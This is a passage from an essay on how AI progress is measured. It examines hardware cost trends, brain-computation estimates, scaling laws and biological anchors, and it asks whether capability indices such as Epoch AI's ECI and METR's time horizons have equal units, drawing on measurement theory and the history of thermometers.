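It is difficult to make an old list and a modern one equally selective. One way is to take a general chronology from around 1900 and keep the 25 events it gives the most space, then do the same with a modern chronology. The comparison should cover only recorded history, because scientists in 1900 thought the Earth was far younger than it is. Researchers could also trace individual entries. If modern compilers have dropped most of the nineteenth-century events on the old lists but kept the ancient ones, then events lose their places as they age, and researchers could estimate how quickly this happens and correct for it.

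Lists can also be biased against recent discoveries, because people can take decades to recognise that a discovery was important. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in 1866, but other scientists mostly ignored it until 1900, so someone compiling a list that year would have missed it. Three nineteenth-century milestones on such a list would therefore be strong evidence of recency bias. One would be weaker evidence of real acceleration, since some of the missing milestones may not have been recognised yet.

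## Hardware trends as evidence about capability

The cost of computation, one of the measures Drexler proposed, seems to avoid the problem with milestone lists because no historian has to judge how important each calculation is. People use charts of how many calculations $1,000 buys to argue both that computation has become cheaper at the stated rate and that machines have become more capable as a result. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker.

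### Computation per dollar since 1900

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century by the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. His points bend upward on a log axis, so growth was faster than exponential. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had drawn a similar curve through about 150 machines in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He found that computation per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980.

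The economist William Nordhaus later assembled a longer series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers 253 devices and goes back to 1850. His unit of computer power is the speed of a person who, calculating by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. His series is not completely independent of Moravec's, because he used Moravec's formula for comparing machines and some of Moravec's estimates for hand calculation. The table shows how long computation per dollar took to double.

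| Period | Kurzweil | Moravec | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1940s | 3 years | 4 years | little growth |
| Mid-1940s to 1980 | 2 years (to 1966) | 2 years | 1.9 years |
| After 1980 | 1 year by about 2000 | 18 months, then 1 year | 1.1 years |

The three series agree well after the war but poorly before it. Nordhaus found that the best pre-war machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil, and that the cost of a calculation had barely fallen. His statistical test puts the most likely break in the trend at 1944, around the time engineers moved from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. His early data are crude, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three, but that is too small to explain the difference between his slow pre-war growth and Moravec's thousandfold rise.

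Growth did not speed up smoothly after the war either. Nordhaus's rates imply a doubling time of 1.5 years in 1945–55, which lengthened to 3.2 years by 1975–85, dropped to 0.9 in the following decade and then rose slightly. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The formula he fitted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book, implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2023. But in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

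Kurzweil also offers a model of why the acceleration should continue. He assumes that computing speed per dollar, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to V multiplied by total spending on computing, N:

V = c₁W,  dW/dt = c₂NV

If N grows exponentially, V grows double exponentially. But nobody has measured W, and different assumptions about the feedback give different curves. Kurzweil himself notes that if knowledge grew in proportion to its own square, it would become infinite at a finite date. So the model adds little to the evidence from the machines.

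### How the doubling time depends on what is counted

A growth rate that covers both adding machines and supercomputers needs a measure that applies to both. Nordhaus started with the time a machine takes to add, then used instructions per second, and finally used suites of programs that include chess and simulations of quantum physics. Joining these measures into one index could have introduced a drift. To check, he and a colleague timed an ordinary Dell computer on simple addition and multiplication, and found it 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation. The index gave 410 billion. An error of that size hardly affects a growth rate measured over a century and a half.

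Over short periods the choice of measure matters much more. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks for office computers, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, on the same 30 machines over the same 11 months. One gave an improvement of 38% a year and the other 24%. The official US price index for personal computers fell 29% a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's cost of computation fell 58% a year between 1990 and 2002. These are continuous rates, on which 69% means halving every year. Part of the gap is because the price of a computer also covers its disks, ports and case, which have become cheaper more slowly than its arithmetic.

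Epoch AI's figures for AI hardware vary in the same way.

| What Epoch AI counts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Total computing power of Nvidia's chips, since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, over one year | 4.6× | 5 months |
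| Computation used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |

These figures can all be right. Epoch AI reports that sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a trend includes that surge if it starts in 2022 but not if it starts in 2024. The figure for agents comes from Epoch AI's November *Data Insights*, which also reports that the arithmetic capacity of chips grew only 2.6 times. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the measure, because arithmetic speed alone does not determine how fast a chip can run a finished model. The number of chips is also a poor guide to computing power. Broadcom's shipments of one kind of AI chip rose by about 65% in one quarter, but their computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

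None of these curves is circular by construction, because they measure hardware in physical units. If engineers had stopped improving computers, the same procedures would have given flat lines, and Nordhaus's procedure did give a nearly flat one for the decades before 1944. But the growth rate still depends on the choice of quantity and starting year, and a person could pick an accurate doubling time anywhere between five and ten months from the table.

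Hardware trends are also subject to selection effects. Training computation for notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, a research publisher that uses Epoch's database. But about half of the 1,102 notable models have no computation figure, including many of the newest leading models. If companies disclose least about their largest training runs, the true growth has been faster than this estimate.

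A hardware trend also has to use the same unit throughout. Kurzweil's figures up to 2000 count conventional calculations, but his projections from 2000 onward count the simpler operations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. By his estimate, the switch equals about six years of progress. This is a small case of circularity by calibration, because the change of unit would have raised the projected part of the curve even if chips had not improved.

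### Insect, mouse and human marks

A chart of computation per dollar shows nothing about intelligence unless someone adds a comparison with brains. Kurzweil's and Moravec's charts mark the computing power of animal and human brains, and readers naturally take the date when the curve crosses the human mark as the date when machines will match people.

Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate the computing power needed to match the human brain. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach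 that speed before 2030.

The scaling step is shaky because its result depends on how brain size is measured. Moravec also gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 times as large, and the human mark falls to one million MIPS. The animal marks depend on the original estimate of 100 million MIPS for the human brain. Dividing that by 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, or 100 MIPS for a housefly with 100,000 neurons and 70,000 MIPS for a mouse with about 70 million.

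Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the human brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, or 1/30 of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But this check is circular, because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency and could have fitted almost any result to his estimate. If Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the power, an efficiency of 1/300 would have seemed plausible too.

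Other estimates are much higher. Kurzweil used 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2001 and 10¹⁶ in 2005, against Moravec's 10¹⁴, and added that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. Grace (2015) cites an estimate of 10¹⁸ by the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for emulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons. Raising the mark by a factor k delays the crossing by

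delay = doubling time × log₂ k

and log₂ 1,000 is almost exactly 10. Moving the human mark up a thousandfold, from Kurzweil's lower figure to his higher one, therefore delays the crossing by ten doublings.

| Doubling time of computation per dollar | Delay from a mark 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 18 months | 15 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 3.2 years (Nordhaus's slowest post-war decade) | 32 years |

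Kurzweil says that even errors of several orders of magnitude shift his dates by relatively few years. He is right under his own formula, where the crossing moves only from 2023 to about 2031. But this depends on growth staying very fast. If growth slows, the same error in the brain mark shifts the date further. Errors in the level of the curve also shift the date. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out that the axis of an early Nordhaus chart appears to be mislabelled by about seven orders of magnitude. The mislabelling doesn't affect the growth rate, but a brain mark placed on that axis would have given a crossing date wrong by 23 doubling times.

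Computing power per dollar seems to have fallen short of Kurzweil's forecast. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, could perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second at its peak, but it cost tens of thousands of dollars. That is roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, about a hundredth of what he predicted for that year. Gaming chips offered more computing power per dollar but still fell well short of his prediction.

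Even if the curve had crossed the mark on time, that would not have shown that computers could do what people do. Kurzweil accepts that his brain figure covers only the hardware, and he argues separately that scientists will learn how the brain's software works. Moravec notes that in 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran on a 50-MIPS computer, which by Moravec's conversion has half the power of a housefly. He also puts a person's ability at general calculation below a millionth of a MIPS. The computing power that matches a person can therefore vary by fourteen orders of magnitude depending on the task, and the human mark is one point in that range.

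Moravec has a good historical argument that hardware matters. He says AI programs had only about 1 MIPS to work with from 1960 to 1990, because grants shrank and more researchers shared the money. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work. But general computing power had grown a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, so by his own account AI made little progress despite a steep hardware curve, because progress depended on how much computation researchers could actually use.

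In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose computers he meant. Hanson argued that if progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, one could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. The question still matters for Epoch AI's totals. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, also from Epoch, explains that much of the world's AI computing power is used outside the top laboratories, so total chip sales can rise quickly while the share used for the leading models shrinks or grows.

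### Thorstad's argument from sublinear growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will soon become many times more intelligent than people. He accepts that hardware has improved exponentially but denies that intelligence has kept pace. He argues that if intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

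Thorstad has two main pieces of evidence. The first comes from Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. The second is a reductio. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad doubts that anyone can interpret this claim in a way that makes it both true and useful.

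Moravec's chess data show the same pattern. Chess computers rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. They gained about 80 points per doubling (1,900 points over 23 doublings), and better programming contributed to that gain.

However, the straight line comes partly from the definition of chess ratings. In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score ten points for every one that the weaker player scores. A lead of 1,900 points makes the expected ratio about 56,000 to 1. Measured by that ratio, chess strength grew exponentially, but by far less than the ten-million-fold increase in search. Thorstad's weaker claim, that performance rose more slowly than computation, therefore holds on this measure too. His stronger claim, that exponential hardware growth yields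 at best linear gains, fails because it depends on which measure of performance one picks.

Thorstad asks his opponents for a plausible metric that grows exponentially, and writes that none has appeared. METR's time horizon, published a year later, does grow exponentially, but it doesn't measure capability in equal units, so its growth alone can't show that intelligence is growing exponentially too.

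Thorstad also doubts that the hardware trend can last. He cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace of improvement by spending far more on research. This is a fair objection to extending the curve, but it does not cast doubt on the past trend.

### The reply from scaling laws

Scaling laws provide the best-measured link between computation and what AI models do. Researchers train a series of language models with increasing amounts of computation and record each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The loss falls along a power law,

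L = a × C^(−b)

where C is the computation used in training and a and b are constants. In the 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues that Thorstad cites, b is about 0.05 when the researchers choose the size of the model well for the computation available. Ten times as much computation then lowers the loss by about 11%.

The scaling law is a reply to the suspicion that hardware growth has no definite connection with performance. It held over many orders of magnitude and could have failed at any of them. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the law predicts that the loss will fall by nearly 8% a year.

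Thorstad answers that such a power law gives much less than proportional returns. At fivefold growth a year, computation doubles every five months, but the loss takes eight to nine years to halve. He adds that most researchers who study scaling laws expect the current growth in inputs to slow, and that too little data or too small a model can limit the gains from more computation.

How much this weakens the other side's case depends on how much capability a given fall in the loss adds. A model that predicts text slightly better may be able to do something entirely new, or may only phrase its answers a little better. Scaling laws relate computation to prediction error, but they don't establish how prediction error relates to capability.

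They also describe models with a particular design and training method, and both designs and methods improve. Epoch finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. Even a 9-fold annual fall is far faster than the fall in the cost of computation in any decade Nordhaus studied, so better software must account for much of it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* likewise predicts that efficiency gains will let smaller, cheaper models quickly match today's best. The amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, and a fixed human mark on a hardware chart does not account for this.

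### Biological anchors

The most elaborate attempt to connect hardware with capability was a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. She wanted to forecast when AI would become "transformative", meaning it would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it, rather than when a computer would run as fast as a brain.

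She based her estimates of the training requirement, called "anchors", on biology. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the evolution that led to humans. Between them are estimates for a model with about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, and for three versions of a neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain. The three versions differ in how long the network must act before it receives feedback on its performance.

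Cotra assigned a probability to each anchor and combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, algorithms and spending. Her median date was around 2050. The anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, or 56 doublings. If only hardware improves, with a doubling time of two years, switching from the lowest anchor to the highest delays the forecast by more than a century. The factor of 1,000 that Kurzweil could dismiss is small by comparison. Her median therefore depended heavily on how she spread the probability, and she gave most of it to the three neural-network anchors.

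Cotra's anchors could at least be tested against evidence, unlike a mark on a price chart, because each implied that a particular amount of training would be enough to produce a transformative system. Training runs passed 10²⁴ operations by 2022 without transforming the world, which counts against the lifetime anchor, the lowest, if it is taken at face value. The highest estimate in Our World in Data's chart is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is nearly a thousand times the lifetime anchor but still about a hundred-trillionth of the evolutionary one. In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for what a transformative system would need to do.

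## Why a growth rate needs a scale with equal units

Hardware charts at least use equal units. The step from one trillion to two trillion operations per second is as large as the step from nine trillion to ten trillion. Nobody has shown that any measure of AI capability has equal units, and without them the growth rate depends on how somebody numbered the axis.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

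In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to study whether human sensations could be measured. After seven years of debate, its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed classifying scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing the information they represent.

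| Scale | Changes that do no harm | Example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Hardness of minerals | "B is better than A" |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | "B to C was a bigger step than A to B" |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | "C is twice as good as B" |

Each scale also supports the claims in the rows above it. "Twice as hot" has no meaning in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because 20°C is twice 10°C but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the step from 20°C to 40°C is twice as big as the step from 10°C to 20°C on both scales.

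Saying that AI progress is speeding up means comparing the sizes of steps, which requires an interval scale. Saying that capability doubles every seven months requires a ratio scale, because doubling needs a true zero. Stevens gives a simple test: a scale is not an interval scale if it would serve its purpose equally well with all its values squared. He classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they were meant to approximate equal intervals.

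### One ranking, three kinds of growth

Suppose a company releases four models a year apart, each better than the last. One analyst gives each model a score x, another uses 2 to the power x, and a third uses the base-2 logarithm of x.

| Model | x | 2 to the power x | log x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 1.58 |
| D | 4 | 16 | 2 |

All three analysts rank the models in the same order. But progress is linear in the first column of scores, where the step from C to D is as large as the step from A to B. It is exponential in the second, where the step from C to D is four times as large, and slowing in the third, where it is less than half as large.

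An analyst can treat any series in which each model beats the one before in the same way, stretching some gaps and squeezing others to produce any rising curve without changing the order. So if a measure gives only an order, the analyst chooses its growth law. "Exponential" describes capability only if something other than the trend fixes the scale. If an analyst picks the second column because it makes a neat exponential, and then reports exponential growth, the fit is circular by calibration.

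The choice of scale also affects forecasts, because it changes which curve looks simplest. A straight line through the first column predicts 5 for the next model, and an exponential through the second predicts 32, which is the same result on the second scale. But an analyst who prefers straight lines would fit one to the second column and predict 19, which is only 4.25 on the first scale.

### Lewis's case against the existing measures

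In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, published in August 2026, Lewis argues that no current measure of AI capability has equal units. He divides the inference from a score into two steps, from the score to whatever the test measures, and from that to the thing people care about. A ranking can be right even if both steps are fairly loose. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would say they are 50% better. A claim about size needs both steps to hold almost as strictly as laws of nature. They do in sprinting, where someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional.

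Lewis finds this kind of gap in each of the usual measures. Elo ratings can be converted into a true ratio scale, but that scale measures only the odds of winning. The best chess programs would not lose to a human in a million games, yet few people would call them a million times better at chess. The odds also depend on how well a contest detects differences in ability. If Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, an employer who can detect differences of 1% will hire Alice almost every time, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose nearly at random, even though Alice's advantage is the same in both cases.

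Scaling laws use error in predicting text as their measure. Like human reaction time or memory for digits, this error has exact units and some connection with intelligence. But a memory athlete who can repeat hundreds of digits is not dozens of times more intelligent than someone who can repeat seven.

The spacing between ECI scores depends partly on the assumption that a model's accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, except when the benchmark is too easy or too hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind the index, makes this assumption. Lewis adds that the benchmarks change along with the models.

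The measures also give very different sizes for particular steps. Many people found the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lewis reports that the later jump was about twice as large as the earlier one in Epoch's framework, and about 30 times as large in minutes of time horizon. All of these measures put the three models in the same order.

### One version step against all earlier progress

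Lewis argues that if minutes measure capability in equal units, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress since the first computers. The 50% time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of 426 minutes.

Lewis admits that this may be an unfair criticism. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and the error bars at that length are very wide. On the 80% horizon, the same step is only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than all progress up to Opus 4.1 at both success rates, and those estimates are more precise. Any exponential has this oddity. A quantity that doubles every six months always gains more in the latest seven months than in all the time before. Multiplying the minutes by a constant or adding a constant to them doesn't help, since the relative sizes of the steps stay the same.

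Some quantities do grow like this. The computing power of the world's AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022, so the chips added in the past eight months have more computing power than all the earlier ones combined, and nobody finds that absurd. Lewis's argument therefore relies on the judgement that capability differs from a stock of chips, and that Opus 4.6 was not a bigger advance than everything before it, so it isn't a proof. Most people who used both models would probably agree with that judgement. Anyone who does can't treat minutes as equal units of capability, but can still say that the tasks got longer.

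### Hours, dollars and logarithmic intuitions

An obvious reply is that hours are real units. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob (2026) argues that benchmark scores can't show speed-ups, because designers choose the mix of tasks, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. But Vaintrob is less worried about measures with "natural" units, such as METR's time horizons and the profits that AI agents earn.

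Lewis accepts that hours are equal units of time, but does not accept that they are equal units of capability. Running a model on twice as much hardware can halve its response time without making it any smarter. He also suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability would look exponential when measured in hours. The statement that AI systems can complete tasks twice as long every seven months is still a proper ratio claim about task length, but turning it into a claim about capability requires another argument.

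Money might provide that argument, since employers pay for work by the hour and a system that can do jobs twice as long may be twice as useful. The evidence for this is weak so far. According to Lewis, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers went from a 20% slowdown with AI to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. Lewis thinks direct economic measures, such as what people will pay for a better model, are the least bad option because they measure something people want to know. But what a model is worth depends on competitors, products and habits as well as on its capability.

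A growth rate measured in equal units is meaningful, but it doesn't necessarily continue. A commenter on his essay agrees that revenue is a good number, but notes that if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

A subtler objection is that people may judge improvements in ability on a logarithmic scale, much as eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of light or sound intensity. If so, a version step that feels small could be enormous, and the exponential chart could still be right.

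Lewis answers that anyone who accepts this must also apply it to people. A child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would then improve by many orders of magnitude. An AI system could also be a hundred times better than the average expert and still fall far short of the best one, since it is hard to say how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. He adds that METR offered the time horizon as an intuitive measure, so it is awkward for the measure's defenders to dismiss intuition.

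Researchers know that hearing compresses the scale of physical intensity because they can measure a sound's intensity with instruments and compare it with how loud listeners say it is. Nobody has an instrument that measures AI capability independently of the tests and impressions in dispute, so the logarithmic theory may be true, but there is no way to check it yet.

Intuition gives slightly more than a ranking. Lewis points out that people can often compare large gaps. Almost everyone would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, although they could not say how many times further. Similarly, it can be reasonable to claim that one advance in AI was bigger than another when the difference is very large.

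### Michell's charge against psychometrics

Psychologists have argued about equal units for much longer than AI researchers have. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) said that anyone who wants to measure a mental attribute must show that it is a quantity, meaning that its levels differ by amounts that add up, as lengths do, and must also build a procedure for estimating those amounts. He accused psychologists of building the procedures without showing that the attributes are quantities.

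In 2000 he went further in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, arguing that psychometrics, the field that builds mental tests, had accepted the hypothesis that abilities are quantities without testing it, and had then ignored the omission. He called this a pathology of science and partly blamed Stevens, who had defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. Under that definition, a procedure can count as measurement even if there is no quantity to measure.

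In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied that the charge does not fit item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test takers' ability and test items' difficulty together. (The ECI comes from a model of this kind.) Researchers routinely test these models against data and often reject them. Such a test can't isolate the assumption that ability is a quantity, because it also tests other assumptions, such as the shape of the curve that links ability to success. But scientists can never test a hypothesis entirely alone, so this problem is not specific to psychology.

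Michell replied that he had accused psychometricians, not their models. He added in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that a good fit proves little when test-makers throw out the items that fit badly. With enough effort, they could assemble a test to fit almost any model. The fit is then circular evidence for the model, because the items were selected to fit it.

He also described a paradox. If a test involved no luck or careless slips, everyone would solve every item up to their own level and none above it. The results would put people and items in order but would contain no information about the distances between them, because in an ordinary test those distances are estimated from how often people fail easy items and pass hard ones. Better testing conditions would therefore make the equal units disappear, which doesn't usually happen when measurement improves. The paradox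 remains if chance is only noise, but Lewis mentions that chance may be part of ability itself, in which case the pattern of failures carries real information.

Michell did name a way to look for quantity beyond order, known as double cancellation. These made-up scores show how it works.

| | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 70% | 55% | 50% |
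| Middling model | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Weak model | 45% | 40% | 20% |

The models rank in the same order on every benchmark, and the benchmarks rank in the same order of difficulty for every model. Suppose a score depends only on the difference between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty.

The middling model scores higher on the easy benchmark (60%) than the strong model does on the medium one (55%), so the step in difficulty from easy to medium must be larger than the step in ability from middling to strong. The strong model scores higher on the hard benchmark (50%) than the weak model does on the easy one (45%), so the distance in ability from weak to strong must be larger than the distance in difficulty from easy to hard. Subtracting the first two steps from these distances leaves a larger step from weak to middling than from medium to hard. The middling model should then score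 higher on the hard benchmark than the weak model does on the medium one, but it scores lower (30% against 40%). Therefore, no set of abilities and difficulties in equal units can produce this table.

Researchers could run this check on AI systems, though real scores are noisy. A failure would not prove that ability isn't a quantity. As Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out, ability may be a quantity even if some items separate strong from weak test takers more sharply than others do. The ECI allows for such differences between benchmarks. Michell regarded these checks as second best. He wanted a theory of what makes one problem require exactly twice as much ability as another, and neither psychology nor AI research has one.

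He would have excused researchers who admitted that they were assuming a quantity and that the assumption still needed testing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly meets this standard by stating its straight-line assumption, but people who quote the resulting curve usually leave the assumption out.

### How scientists validated thermometers

Scientists once had much the same problem with thermometers and eventually solved it, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to compare its volume with the temperature. But measuring the temperature required a thermometer, which needed a liquid that expands evenly. NYU's course notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce a comparison of thermometers filled with three different liquids. Their readings agree at the freezing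 and boiling points of water but nowhere in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even the two fixed points were hard to establish. In the 1770s the best thermometers disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of the water, which then reached 112°C before it boiled explosively. Scientists got a stable point by measuring the temperature of the steam above boiling water, at a standard pressure, instead of the water itself.

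De Luc also tried to find the best liquid for a thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should mix to a temperature halfway between freezing and boiling, and he calculated other temperatures in the same way. On his scale water froze at 0 degrees and boiled at 80, so the halfway point was 40. Mercury read 38.6 there and alcohol 33.7, so he chose mercury. But he assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by each degree, which the chemist John Dalton denied.

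In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which required no theory of heat. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than five degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees. Regnault rejected mercury for high temperatures and kept air. The test was not circular, because the air thermometers could have failed it. But it could not establish equal units, because the air thermometers would still agree if someone squared all their readings.

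Temperature got equal units from a theory that linked it to heat and work. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define a scale on which "all degrees have the same value". A unit of heat that dropped by one degree in an ideal engine would do the same work anywhere on the scale. After he accepted that engines turn heat into work, he redefined temperature in 1854 by the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in to the heat it gives out. According to NYU's notes, 200 degrees on an air thermometer is about 180 on the 1848 scale, while the 1854 scale stays within half a degree of the air thermometer up to 300.

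In terms of the later theory, the 1848 scale is the logarithm of the 1854 scale. Physicists therefore had to choose between a scale and its logarithm, which is also the choice between the time horizon and the ECI. Both temperature scales had equal units in some sense. Physicists kept the 1854 scale, which agreed with gas thermometers and made the gas laws simple.

They still had to connect it to real instruments, because no real gas behaves ideally. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier assumed that the air thermometer was nearly right, used it to estimate its own error, and recalibrated it. Repeating the procedure should give smaller and smaller corrections. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The method starts with circular reasoning, but it can still fail, because the corrections might not shrink or different gases might not converge on the same values.

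AI measurement has something like fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and testers who still have access to a model can run it again under the same conditions. But two fixed points determine only where the numbers start and how large they are, not the spacing in between, as the three liquids show. Epoch also says it may revisit its two points.

Different measures also agree to some extent. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. This is useful evidence that the two measures rank models similarly, but they agree on spacing only after taking the logarithm of the time horizon, and no one has yet established which measure should be transformed. Researchers could follow Regnault by building the same index from two separate sets of benchmarks and checking whether both versions give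 the same gaps between the same models.

AI measurement lacks Thomson's step, a law that ties a unit of capability to a fixed amount of something else. Lewis thinks scaling laws might one day lead to such a law, because they are unusually regular. At present, scaling laws relate computation to prediction error, so AI measurement is closer to De Luc's position than to Thomson's.

### What any order-preserving scale keeps

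Many useful findings don't require a scale with equal units. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the ECI record to 130 on 20 June 2024. If Epoch squared all its scores, the 130 would become 16,900, but the same model would still have set the record on the same date. The median model also remains the median, as Stevens noted, but the average score can move to a different position in the ranking.

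A change of scale preserves a ranking only if the ranking was clear to begin with. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but their error ranges overlap almost completely. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives a harder case from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. One system might solve 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, while another solves 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest. Which system is better at mathematics depends on how much the hardest problems count.

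Delays also don't depend on the scale, because they are measured in calendar time, which has equal units. If one company reaches the level of GPT-5 ten months after OpenAI did, it is ten months behind on every scale. Some comparisons of speed don't depend on the scale either. If one company takes a year to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5 and another takes two, the first is faster over that stretch on any scale. But AI systems in 2023 and in 2026 covered different stretches, so we can't tell which year had faster progress without knowing the size of each stretch.

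## Benchmark indices built from tests chosen to separate current models

Epoch AI built the ECI to measure each of those stretches. The index uses benchmark scores, and a single benchmark can distinguish models only over a short range of ability, because models below that range all score about zero and models above it all get nearly full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, gives two examples. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

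### How benchmarks enter and leave use

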